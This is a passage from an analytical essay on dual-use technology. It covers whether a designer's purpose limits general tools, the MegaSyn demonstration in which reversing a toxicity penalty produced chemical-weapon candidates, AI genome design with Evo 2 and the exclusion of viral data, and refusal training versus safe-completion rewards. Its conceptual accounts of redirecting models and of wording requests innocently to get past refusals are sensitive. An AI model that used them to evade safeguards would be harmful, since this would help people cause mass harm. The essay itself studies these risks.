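| 100 times faster | about 83,000 chips | about 15,000 chips |
| 2 times faster | about 1,000,000 chips | about 81,000 chips |

As customers with large, suitable workloads leave general processors, less money goes into those processors, and they improve even more slowly. Each new generation of chips also costs more to manufacture. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to 4 by 2014–16.

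These figures are now dated. Thompson and Spanuth claim only that users will stop sharing one fast-improving type of processor, not that computers will lose abilities. Their leading example of an application that benefits from specialized hardware is deep learning, the method behind today's general AI models, so narrower chips helped make much broader software possible. Cloud companies also rent out specialized processors, which gives small users access to hardware they could never have commissioned themselves.

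AI models could in principle split up in the same way. By Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning, a specialized model is most attractive when general models are improving slowly, but so far they have improved very fast. Many specialized AI products are also just fine-tuned versions of general models, and Wang and colleagues count even those that make only one kind of prediction as general-purpose. General models are also now used for work that task-specific ones used to do, including hiring and lending decisions. A specialized model may well be more accurate or cheaper for a particular job, but this makes little difference to misuse while general models remain available.

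Many technologies outside computing have stayed narrow in use. The cotton gin had major effects, but it only cleaned cotton. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the features of a potential general-purpose technology, according to Bekar and colleagues, but engineers had not made them efficient enough to spread widely.

Histories of technology can easily give the impression that technologies tend toward generality, because they mostly cover the successful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand inventions each start with one use and ten of them later become general. Someone who studies only those ten will find that every one began narrow and broadened, even though the chance of a narrow invention broadening was only one in a hundred. Bresnahan chose the computer, the personal computer and the internet because they had become important general-purpose technologies. This is a sensible way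 to study how such technologies begin, but it can't show how often narrow inventions become general. To estimate that, a historian would have to list the inventions of some past year, including the forgotten ones, and follow them all.

### How much of the premise survives

Not every important technology becomes general-purpose. The cotton gin, for example, never did. If only general-purpose technologies counted as important, the rule that important technologies become general-purpose would be true by definition and useless for prediction.

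The narrower claim that some families of technology tend to become more general holds up fairly well. These families include components that other inventors can combine and tools whose buyers are spread over many markets. Even these may not become more general if a few large customers make specialization profitable, the product remains too inefficient to spread, or its owner keeps outsiders from adding uses.

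The case for generality is much stronger for computing and AI, and it doesn't depend on a historical trend. A programmable computer is general because of how it works, and a large language model because of how its developers train it. Either could become a smaller part of the economy without becoming less general.

The argument about misuse can therefore start from computing and AI as they are. Anyone applying it to a new technology has to show that the technology is general, for instance that users can give it new tasks without rebuilding it. A new vaccine would probably fail that test, though the laboratory methods behind it might pass.

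## Why a designer's purpose does not limit what a tool can do

Computers and large language models are general even if other technologies are not, so for them the argument about intent next depends on its second premise, that a designer's purpose does not limit what a general tool can do. Taken literally, this is close to obvious, since a hammer hits whatever its owner swings it at. But the premise has to allow for the fact that a designer's purpose has some influence on how people use a tool. Most customers follow the manufacturer's instructions, and designers can sometimes shape a product so that it serves one end and not another.

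### What a tool is for and what it can do

Philosophers of technology separate an object's function from everything else it can do. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, explain the difference with use plans. A use plan is a series of considered actions, some involving objects, that someone carries out to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, a person puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds, and so on. In their view, designing is mainly working out such a plan and telling others about it. Describing a new object for the plan is optional.

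An object's function is then a capacity that helps a plan succeed. Someone can justifiably say that an object has a function if they believe that it has the capacity, believe that the plan works partly because of that capacity, have grounds for both beliefs, and have either passed the plan on to others or learned of it from its designer. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because the noise and pollution don't help anyone travel.

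Functions of this kind can change while the object stays the same. People take an occasional high dose of aspirin to relieve pain, and many take a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. The plan for preventing clots came later and didn't require a new drug. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, the same tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in the other.

Houkes and Vermaas also distinguish proper use from effective use. Proper use follows a plan that society has institutionalised, usually because recognised designers produced it. Effective use follows any plan that is a sensible way to reach its goal. Opening a paint can with a screwdriver is improper but works well enough. They don't discuss crime, but their terms apply to it. Someone who works out how to defraud pensioners by telephone has made a use plan for the telephone, and it may be very effective. If the fraudster teaches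 the plan to others who have good reason to think it works, the telephone also has a function in that plan.

A designer's purpose still influences people who care about it. Scheele (2006) argues in *Social Norms in Artefact Use* that proper functions give people "institutional reasons" to use things in one way rather than another. An office worker acts on such a reason by leaving the fire extinguisher on the wall even though it would make a handy doorstop. These reasons probably have little effect on someone already prepared to break the law.

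The designer's plan for a general tool also specifies very little. Houkes and Vermaas note that mobile phones with more and more features have a part in many plans at once, or clearly in none. The developers of a language model provide little more than a plan to describe a task in words, and the user supplies the rest, including the goal.

In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, the philosopher Don Ihde (2008) argues that many accounts of technology commit a "designer fallacy" by describing a designer who shapes compliant material to an idea and users who then use the result as intended. He compares this to the "intentional fallacy," literary critics' term for assuming that a text means whatever its author intended. Ihde objects to such accounts of technology because materials have their own limits and possibilities, and different cultures use the same object in different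 ways. For example, several inventors of early typewriters wanted to help blind people write, but offices later bought typewriters for quite different reasons.

### Foreseeing other uses

Designers can't reliably foresee every use of a tool, so they can't design against all the bad ones. In a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton examined why foresight fails. Sometimes people don't know enough, or they make a mistake, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They can also want the intended result so much that they never consider what else might follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Merton warned against assuming that all unforeseen consequences are bad. Aspirin's effect on blood clots, for example, turned out to be beneficial.

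In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a further difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", in a line quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that change becomes harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

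Apart from describing the dilemma of control, Collingridge's work is largely about how to cope with it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of this work. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct easily, and keeping several options open so that nobody depends on just one. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more choices than a few very large, specialised plants. By this reasoning, an AI developer that keeps a model on its own servers is in a better position than one that lets people download it, because it can still change or withdraw the model.

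The dilemma seems less severe for misuse than for side effects. In 1900, nobody could have worked out what cars would do to cities by examining a car. But a designer can ask how a malicious person might use any tool without waiting for years of experience. The designer won't think of every scheme, but may well think of the worst type. Genus and Stirling likewise argue that, in technology policy generally, the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions about other technologies.

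So some misuses go unforeseen because nobody looked for them. But they are also harder to find in a general tool, because a tool with thousands of uses has many more possible misuses to check than a tool with one. And a designer who foresees a misuse may have no good way to prevent it. Both problems came up in 2021, when a drug company examined its own software.

### The MegaSyn demonstration

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. Its program MegaSyn proposes new molecules, and machine-learning models predict how strongly each one will act on a chosen target in the body (its activity) and how poisonous it will be (its toxicity). MegaSyn normally rewards predicted activity and penalises predicted toxicity, so its search moves toward molecules that should be both effective and safe.

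Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to speak at a conference about how such software could be misused. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, admit that the company's scientists had never considered the possibility. They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they saw security as a concern for people who handle pathogens or toxic chemicals. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them worry. This oversight is close to what Merton meant by the immediacy of interest.

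For the conference, the scientists changed MegaSyn to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they wanted. These included several known chemical weapons and new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than the known weapons.

The reversal was easy because the program's knowledge of what to avoid is also knowledge of what to seek. In a simplified version, let a be a molecule's predicted activity and t its predicted toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A drug designer ranks molecules by

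a − t,

and someone looking for poisons ranks them by

a + t.

Suppose two molecules both have an activity of 8, but one has a toxicity of 1 and the other a toxicity of 9. A drug designer who subtracts toxicity from activity gets scores of 7 and −1, so the safe molecule ranks first. If toxicity is added instead, the scores are 9 and 17, and the toxic molecule ranks first. Both rankings use the same predictions. Similarly, a nautical chart that marks rocks is equally informative to a captain who wants to avoid them and a wrecker who wants ships to hit them.

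Making the toxicity predictions less accurate would hinder someone looking for poisons, but it would also let more harmful molecules through when the company looked for medicines. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) conclude more generally that the better these methods become at finding molecules for difficult targets, the better they become at finding harmful ones.

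The reversed search also closely resembled the company's normal work. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company had already used MegaSyn to search for medicines that act on the same molecular target as nerve agents, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease. Fabio Urbina, who ran the demonstration, said, "It wasn't any different from something we had done before".

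Nobody synthesised or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The predictions are somewhat credible because the program also generated real chemical weapons. But a search for extreme scores also tends to select molecules whose toxicity the model has overestimated. This error matters little to a drug designer, who would only discard a few harmless molecules, but for someone who wanted a poison, an unknown share of the list would be useless.

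Generating candidates is also an early stage of the work. In *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2*, which used MegaSyn for its intended purpose, the program produced 200 designs for an antiviral drug, and the researchers chose two to synthesise and test. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. The cancer researcher Elana Fertig thought generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up a weapons programme.

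Stańczak and Niazi note that the demonstration showed people can redirect a framework built for medicine with little more than a change of sign, but did not show that the resulting molecules are toxic. The premise about designers depends only on the claim about redirection, for which the evidence is good. However, the people who redirected MegaSyn were experts who had built it, so we can learn little from the case about what a novice could do.

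The scientists were uneasy about the results and decided not to narrow them down further. They left technical details out of the paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. In later slides about the work, Ekins, the company's chief executive, says publishing the paper got more people to engage with dual use, but asks whether it should have been published at all.

### Whether tools are neutral

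Most philosophers of technology reject the view, which MegaSyn might seem to support, that tools are neutral and only people do good or harm with them. Heyndels (2023) observes that explicit defences of this view are hard to find. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt, in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). Pitt argues that only people have values, because values move people to act, and objects don't act on reasons. He also argues that so many people's values influence any design that we would learn almost nothing from saying that the finished object embodies them.

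The most famous counterexample comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Drawing on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built low so that buses could not carry poor and Black New Yorkers to the beach. *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, a response to an earlier book by Pitt, grants that a baseball bat may be neutral, since people can use it for sport or for a racist attack, but calls the claim that the bridges are neutral "disingenuous".

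Other scholars have since questioned Winner's story. Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the parkways were closed to buses anyway, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper argued in the same year that buses did reach the beach by other roads. But the example is useful even if Winner was wrong about Moses. A bridge that is too low for buses keeps them out whether its designer was racist or just saving money on concrete. Because the bridge's height is what keeps buses out, even this case gives no reason to think that a designer's purpose limits anything by itself.

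Much recent work on this subject uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is what an object offers a particular creature. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. The sociologist Jenny Davis adds in *How Artifacts Afford* (2020) that affordances come in degrees. A design can make an action possible or impossible, or just easier or harder.

John Danaher applies similar reasoning to weapons in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A gun doesn't kill anyone by itself, but it makes people much more likely to die in a particular way. He also notes that the neutrality view appeals to inventors because it seems to absolve them of responsibility.

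The philosopher David Morrow argues that a technology can do harm even when none of its users has bad desires, for example by giving each of them more to gain from not cooperating. Morrow's dispute with Pitt is still discussed, most recently by Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) in *The Ethics of Technology*.

The premise about designers holds whether Pitt or his critics are right. If purposes belong to people, as Pitt argues, nothing in the tool restrains a user with a different purpose. If the critics are right, the design makes some uses more likely than others, but the less likely ones usually remain possible. The critics' point still matters, because a designer who can't rule out misuse may be able to make it rarer. Making a harmful act take a little more work may deter many of the people who would otherwise have tried it.

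### Designs that narrow use

A designer can limit what a tool does by building its purpose into it, though this usually makes the tool less useful. Denatured alcohol, for example, is ordinary ethanol with additives that make it foul-tasting or poisonous. It still burns and dissolves things, so factories can use it, and governments can exempt it from the tax on drinks without losing much revenue. The method works because drinkers and factories need different properties from the same liquid. Users that need pure alcohol, such as hospitals and laboratories, can't use the denatured kind, and in the United States they have to get permits for a tax-free supply.

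Making a product dangerous to misuse does not necessarily prevent the misuse. During Prohibition in the 1920s, bootleggers stole industrial alcohol and hired chemists to remove the additives meant to keep people from drinking it. The federal government responded by having manufacturers add more poison, but many people drank the alcohol anyway. In *The Chemist's War* (2010), the journalist Deborah Blum gives an estimate that this policy killed at least 10,000 people.

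Fertiliser is a harder case because ammonium nitrate, a very good source of nitrogen for crops, can also explode. Manufacturers can dilute it with ground limestone to make it harder to turn into a bomb, but this also weakens the fertiliser, since the same compound feeds the crops. Undiluted ammonium nitrate is about 34 percent nitrogen and a common diluted version is about 27 percent, so a farmer has to buy, transport and spread about a quarter more of the diluted version for the same effect.

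Diluting ammonium nitrate fertiliser hinders bomb-makers but doesn't stop them all. The authorities in Northern Ireland restricted undiluted ammonium nitrate in the early 1970s, but the Irish Republican Army continued to make large bombs from fertiliser. Decades later, insurgents in Afghanistan made many of their roadside bombs with diluted fertiliser from Pakistan. Dilution is probably more of an obstacle to someone working alone than to these organised groups, which had time and experience.

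People may also respond to a narrower design by switching to something else. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin changed the pills to make them harder to crush and inject. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), found that many users moved to heroin, and that deaths from heroin and other opioids combined did not fall. Taking a drug to get high isn't deliberately causing harm, but people who do want to cause harm can switch too. A narrower design reduces harm only if the alternatives work less well for them or are harder to get.

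Developers can restrict software with little inconvenience to honest users when the harmful use is easy to recognise. Adobe's Photoshop, for example, blocks detailed images of many banknotes using detection software supplied by central banks, and few honest users need to edit banknotes. But banknotes are unusual because they are standard objects that their issuers can design to be detectable. A scam email has no such mark, and the only difference between it and an honest email may be that its claims are false.

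The more a tool's good and bad uses have in common, the more usefulness it loses when someone narrows it to prevent the bad ones. Factories don't need alcohol that people can drink, so they lose little when additives make it taste bad. Farmers lose more when ammonium nitrate is made harder to use in explosives, because they need the same compound as fertilizer. In drug design the overlap is almost complete, because chemists need to know which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them. General-purpose tools will often be like drug design, since much of their value comes from abilities that are useful for nearly everything.

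It also matters whether users can undo the restriction. MegaSyn's makers built their purpose into the program as a penalty on toxicity, but anyone who could edit the program could reverse the penalty. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on another molecule generator, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds. Its developers have made toxicity filters mandatory and promise to release their models with safety constraints. These safeguards are more than good intentions, but the filters work by predicting toxicity, the same ability that the MegaSyn team used to seek out toxic molecules.

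If the developers release the complete program, a skilled user could probably remove or reverse the filters. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data would be harder to undo, but in this case it would also weaken the filters. The *HybridMolGen* developers also plan to offer their generator as an online service, which can prevent users from changing the filters. Chemists who can only use the online version will have less freedom to adapt it to their own research.

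## Synthetic biology tools that cannot recognise a purpose

MegaSyn's penalty on toxicity reflected its intended purpose, but the basic methods of synthetic biology have no equivalent component. They work the same way whatever the DNA encodes, and so do the AI models that biologists now use to design new sequences.

### Reading, writing and editing DNA

DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and abbreviated A, C, G and T. The New York Times (2026) compares it to a line of text. A gene is a stretch of hundreds or thousands of these letters that a cell uses as instructions, usually for making a protein. A genome is an organism's complete sequence of letters. The human genome has over three billion letters, while many viral genomes have only a few thousand. Some viruses use RNA, a closely related molecule, instead of DNA.

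Sequencing DNA means working out the order of its letters. Biologists put many of the sequences in public databases. Sequencing pathogens has been essential for diagnosing diseases and developing vaccines, as *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* points out, but open access to the sequences also helps anyone who wants to make the pathogens.

DNA synthesis builds a molecule whose letters come in a chosen order. A biologist can send a sequence to a company as a text file and get the DNA by post. The chemistry that attaches a C after a G is the same whether the finished sequence encodes insulin or a toxin.

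Gene editing changes DNA already in a living cell. The best-known method, CRISPR, uses a protein that cuts DNA and a short guide molecule that leads it to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell repairs the cut, and biologists use the repair to disable or alter a gene. Doctors now treat sickle-cell disease this way. The guide works by matching DNA, so it will find its target in a pathogen as readily as in a patient's blood cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) lists a good use and a misuse for each kind of AI-assisted biological work. For gene editing, these are treating disease and changing an organism's hazardous traits.

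It would be hard to restrict any of these methods to harmless sequences, because harm depends on what a whole sequence does in a particular organism. Even a full understanding of a sequence may not reveal what someone wants it for. Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject tiny doses of it to treat muscle spasms.

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem. In 2004 the United States made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) note in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that this definition arguably covered vaccinia, the virus used as the smallpox vaccine.

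### Mousepox and poliovirus

Two experiments from around the turn of the century illustrate these concerns. The first began as pest control. Australia has a plague of mice every four years or so, which costs the grain industry about $75 million, according to The Atlantic Monthly's *Designer Bugs* (2002). In 1988 the virologist Ron Jackson began working in Canberra on a virus that would make pest animals infertile. Jackson meant to start with rabbits but switched to mice and to mousepox, which can wipe out mouse colonies but doesn't harm people. Infected females were supposed to become sterile and pass the virus on. An early version sterilised 70 percent of the females in one strain of mice but failed in two others, so Jackson, the immunologist Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues altered the virus to work in one of those two.

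In January 1998 the team gave the new version of the virus to ten mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox. All ten were dead by the end of the month. Later that year the virus killed 60 percent of a group of mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. "What have we created here?" Ramshaw asked on hearing the result. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so the findings might help someone make smallpox deadlier or more resistant to its vaccine.

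The team published its paper in 2001, and *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' awareness of the dual-use dilemma in biology to that paper. The Australian government had decided that publishing was safer than staying silent. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, this was largely because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen.

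The deaths in the mousepox case were an unplanned result of research on pest control, not of misuse. Jackson's team produced a more lethal virus while still pursuing its original goal, whereas MegaSyn's makers had to decide to look for poisons.

In the second experiment, announced in 2002, Cello, Paul and Wimmer of the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, which is about 7,500 letters long. The virus paralysed or killed mice. Wimmer told a newspaper that the work was meant as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

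The result did not surprise specialists, who had known the sequence since 1981. Epstein and colleagues explain that it changed the policy debate because the scientists had started without any live virus. Before then, a government could hope to keep a pathogen out of the wrong hands by controlling the samples. *Principles of synthetic biology* likewise concludes that access to the natural pathogen is no longer necessary. The biologists who published the sequence in 1981 wanted to understand polio and had little reason to see it as instructions for making the virus. It became instructions because other people improved the technology for writing DNA, mostly for unrelated purposes.

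Some viruses may be harder to make than the poliovirus in the experiment. The smallpox genome is about 25 times as long, and in 2004 specialists still thought that building it from synthetic DNA would be very difficult. Researchers now routinely make viral genomes to study vaccines and antiviral drugs, and many companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences.

### Models that design genomes

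Biological foundation models add design to reading and writing. Evo and its successor Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, learn from DNA in much the same way that a language model learns from text. Given the beginning of a sequence, they estimate how likely each of the four letters is to come next. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of these estimates:

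P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where x₁ is the first letter, x₂ the second and so on, and the bar means "given". To generate DNA, the model picks a letter according to its estimates, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The same estimates can help judge mutations. Suppose a model gives the usual letter at some point in a human gene a probability of 0.6 and a mutated letter 0.03. The mutation is then 20 times less likely, which suggests that evolution has tended to weed it out, perhaps because it damages the protein. Evo 2 was over 90 percent accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

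A model assigns a high probability to a sequence that resembles what evolution has kept. Evolution keeps whatever helps an organism reproduce, in viruses as well as in their hosts. The training therefore does not push a model towards sequences that are good for people.

The most striking use of these models so far had a medical purpose. Drug-resistant microbes cause more than 2.8 million infections and kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. One possible treatment is to infect resistant bacteria with bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that attack only bacteria. Bacteria can become resistant to a single phage, but Brian Hie, a Stanford scientist who worked on the project, expects a mixture of genetically different phages to be harder to resist.

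King, Driscoll and colleagues, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo models to write complete phage genomes. Their template was ΦX174, a phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and whose genome has 5,386 letters and 11 genes. They trained the models further on about 15,000 of its relatives and generated about 700,000 candidates. They had 285 of the most promising made as DNA and put them into bacteria. Sixteen, about 6 percent, produced working viruses.

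Some of the sixteen viruses multiplied faster than ΦX174. Each had 67 to 392 mutations that its nearest natural relative lacked, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025). Mixtures of the viruses overcame *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. Oliver Crook, an Oxford protein chemist who was not involved, told The New York Times that the viruses were still very similar to natural ones and relied on the same biology.

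The phages are safe for people because the scientists picked a template that infects only bacteria, used a harmless laboratory strain as the host, and kept only designs likely to infect it. In tests, the sixteen phages grew in that strain and one related strain but in none of six others. These choices all reflect a medical purpose, but another team using the same models could have chosen differently.

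### Why a DNA model cannot refuse

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, the request is in words, and developers can train the model to decline some such requests. Evo 2, by contrast, takes in DNA letters and produces more of them. Each term in the formula above is the probability of a letter given the earlier letters, and no term represents the user or the user's purpose. A hospital researcher and a terrorist who entered the same sequence would therefore have the same chance of getting any given result.

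Chan and colleagues conclude that biological foundation models "represent no notion of intent" and so cannot refuse a request. They argue that refusal training requires a model that can represent intent and decline. Any safeguard therefore has to work another way, such as by limiting the training data, checking outputs or controlling access.

It might be possible to teach a model to recognise danger instead, but that is different from recognising a purpose. Researchers have found internal features in some protein models that are associated with hazardous designs, though Chan and colleagues call these results preliminary. Even if they are confirmed, a model that blocked every hazardous sequence would also block vaccine research, because someone designing a vaccine has to work with the proteins of a dangerous virus.

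People do not always know which sequences are dangerous either. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The New York Times that there is no consensus on how to judge the risk of a virus that an AI model has designed and no one has seen before.

Another approach is to put a language model in front of the biological tools. CRISPR-GPT, for instance, helps researchers plan gene-editing experiments that they describe in words. The language model in such a system could refuse a suspicious request, but the tools behind it could not, and people who can use those tools directly can bypass the language model. Refusals may also be a poor guide to biological danger. In SPIKE-Bench, a test that Chan and colleagues describe, language models' refusals did little to predict the risk of the protein sequences they wrote.

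### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Developers of a model that can't learn to refuse can still choose what it learns about. Evo 2's developers trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept phages, which infect bacteria, because bacteria have no nucleus. The exclusion is a good test of whether developers can build their intentions into training data.

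*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2, which was trained without data on certain pathogens, did poorly when researchers asked it to predict how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The paper describes a similar loss in ESM3, a protein model whose developers left out viral proteins. When Evo 2's developers announced the model, they said it would not return "productive answers" about the excluded pathogens. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, the model produced random DNA when prompted for human viruses. It did so because it lacked the relevant knowledge, whoever was asking, and not because it refused the request.

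Excluding human viruses from the training data makes a model less useful for medical work like that done during the Covid-19 pandemic, when scientists used protein models to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The exclusion has little effect on phage therapy, because phages remained in the data.

Researchers later found that people could partly restore the ability the exclusion had removed. Hanke and his colleague Thomas Inglesby call the exclusion "commendable" but say it is an open question how far anyone could reverse its effects. Arc released Evo 2 openly, so it can't recall downloaded copies.

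Leaving data out also works only if a model needs those particular data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training set, and acknowledge that they would need to revise their proposals for restricting access to pathogen data if models generalise well from limited kinds of data. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) suggest that large collections of data on unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced capabilities. In that case, developers might not know which data to leave out.

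The exclusion was also voluntary. Hanke praised Evo's developers partly because they acted without any guidance, and other developers may be less careful. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. Its researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

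Evo 2 shows that a developer's decisions can limit what a general model does, at least for a while and for people who use it as released. The limit would be the same whatever the developer's reason for it, as with a low bridge.

### Why biology is less general than software

A sceptic could object that this treats biology too much like computing. A computer will run any valid program, but a cell won't necessarily do anything useful with a new piece of DNA. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes an AI-generated sequence as "several steps away" from being a real threat. Someone still has to make the DNA, assemble it correctly and test it under the right conditions.

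The phage project gives some idea of how hard this is. Its scientists were experts, and biologists had studied their template for nearly a century, yet 269 of their 285 chosen designs failed. Standard software found at most 7 of the template's 11 genes because the genes overlap, so the scientists had to build their own software. They chose ΦX174 as the template partly because its genome was small, and the cost of DNA synthesis made much larger ones impractical. Larger genomes would also probably have more ways to fail.

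Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from written instructions. Chan and colleagues think AI has so far helped people more with digital tasks than physical ones. They know of no published case in which someone used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in experiments that it works. Other researchers think the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated, and laboratory robots may lower it. In one system, robots already grow cells about as well as people do by hand.

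Unlike most programs, an organism can evolve after its release, so even a successful one may not stay as its makers intended. In 1950 Australian scientists released myxomatosis, a virus that kills rabbits, to control the country's enormous rabbit population. The Atlantic Monthly reports that it killed 99 percent of the rabbits at first. Within three years the death rate among the survivors and their descendants had dropped to 95 percent, and it eventually levelled off at about 50 percent, because the virus had become weaker and the rabbits more resistant.

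This objection is largely right about practice, and it limits the sense in which biology is general-purpose. Sequencing, synthesis and editing work on almost any DNA, but the things people make with them are often narrow. A phage that infects two strains of *E. coli* won't infect people, whatever its owner intends. A biologist can therefore limit what some products do by choosing the organism, much as an engineer limits what a blender does through its hardware.

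Laboratory work is difficult, but that does little to weaken the premise that a designer's purpose does not limit what a general tool can do. Failed designs, expensive DNA and a shortage of skill hold people back whatever their aims, and they held back the phage scientists, who had a medical aim. If these obstacles shrink, as people who want better medicines hope, they will also shrink for people who want to cause harm.

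The obstacles matter more for the premise that some harmful users will succeed, because someone with a dangerous DNA sequence still has most of the work to do. Biology's unpredictability makes a planned weapon less likely to work, but it can also produce a dangerous result by accident, as when a team trying to make mice infertile created a virus that killed them.

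## Why an AI model cannot reliably read a user's purpose

In August 2025 OpenAI published an example in which two requests asked its language model o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the request worded like an engineering problem but refused the one worded a little more suspiciously. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) attributes the difference to how OpenAI had trained the model.

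In that method, called refusal training, developers show a model many requests and teach it to answer the ones that seem harmless and decline the ones that seem harmful. A language model can learn this, unlike a DNA model, because requests in words often contain some evidence of what the user wants. But that evidence can be weak. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same work, points out that a person who asks about igniting fireworks might be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building a bomb. Any of them could have sent either version of the question, and the bomb-maker has the most reason to choose the innocent-sounding one.

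### Rewarding safe answers

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an alternative called safe completion, which trains a model to judge how harmful its answer would be instead of sorting requests into good and bad by the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples to consult a written safety policy and choose one of three responses. If the question is harmless, it answers directly. If the topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without the details someone would need to act on it. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

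Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and the training favours those that earn a high reward. Two other models score each response, one for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

With invented scores for three responses to a risky question, the rewards are:

| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
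| Detailed, risky answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| General, safe answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The general answer scores much higher. Training multiplies the two scores, so a completely unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. If training added them instead, an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0 would earn as much as a safe but useless one. A full answer to a harmless question scores 1 on safety, so the model gains nothing by withholding information. The helpfulness score also rewards warnings, alternatives and well-explained refusals, so a model that has to decline scores higher if it does more than say no.

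The formula has no separate term for intent, though the scoring models are given the user's request. OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match. The test used to be whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. It is now whether the response would make the wrongdoing materially easier. For example, a model may now describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms, but not give detailed guidance on stealing a car.

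Stated intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, then under the policy the model should refuse even general information it could give someone else. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, takes the same position. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says they want the knife to kill their sister.

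A model has reason to believe a stated bad purpose more readily than a stated good one, because few people who want an answer would falsely claim to be planning a murder, while anyone might falsely claim to be a safety inspector. The model can therefore learn something from a confession, but very little from the absence of one.

GPT-5 withheld the technical details when OpenAI gave it the innocent-sounding fireworks question. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. This answer is safer than o3's if the user is a bomb-maker, but less useful to a licensed firework technician, who has to look up the details elsewhere.

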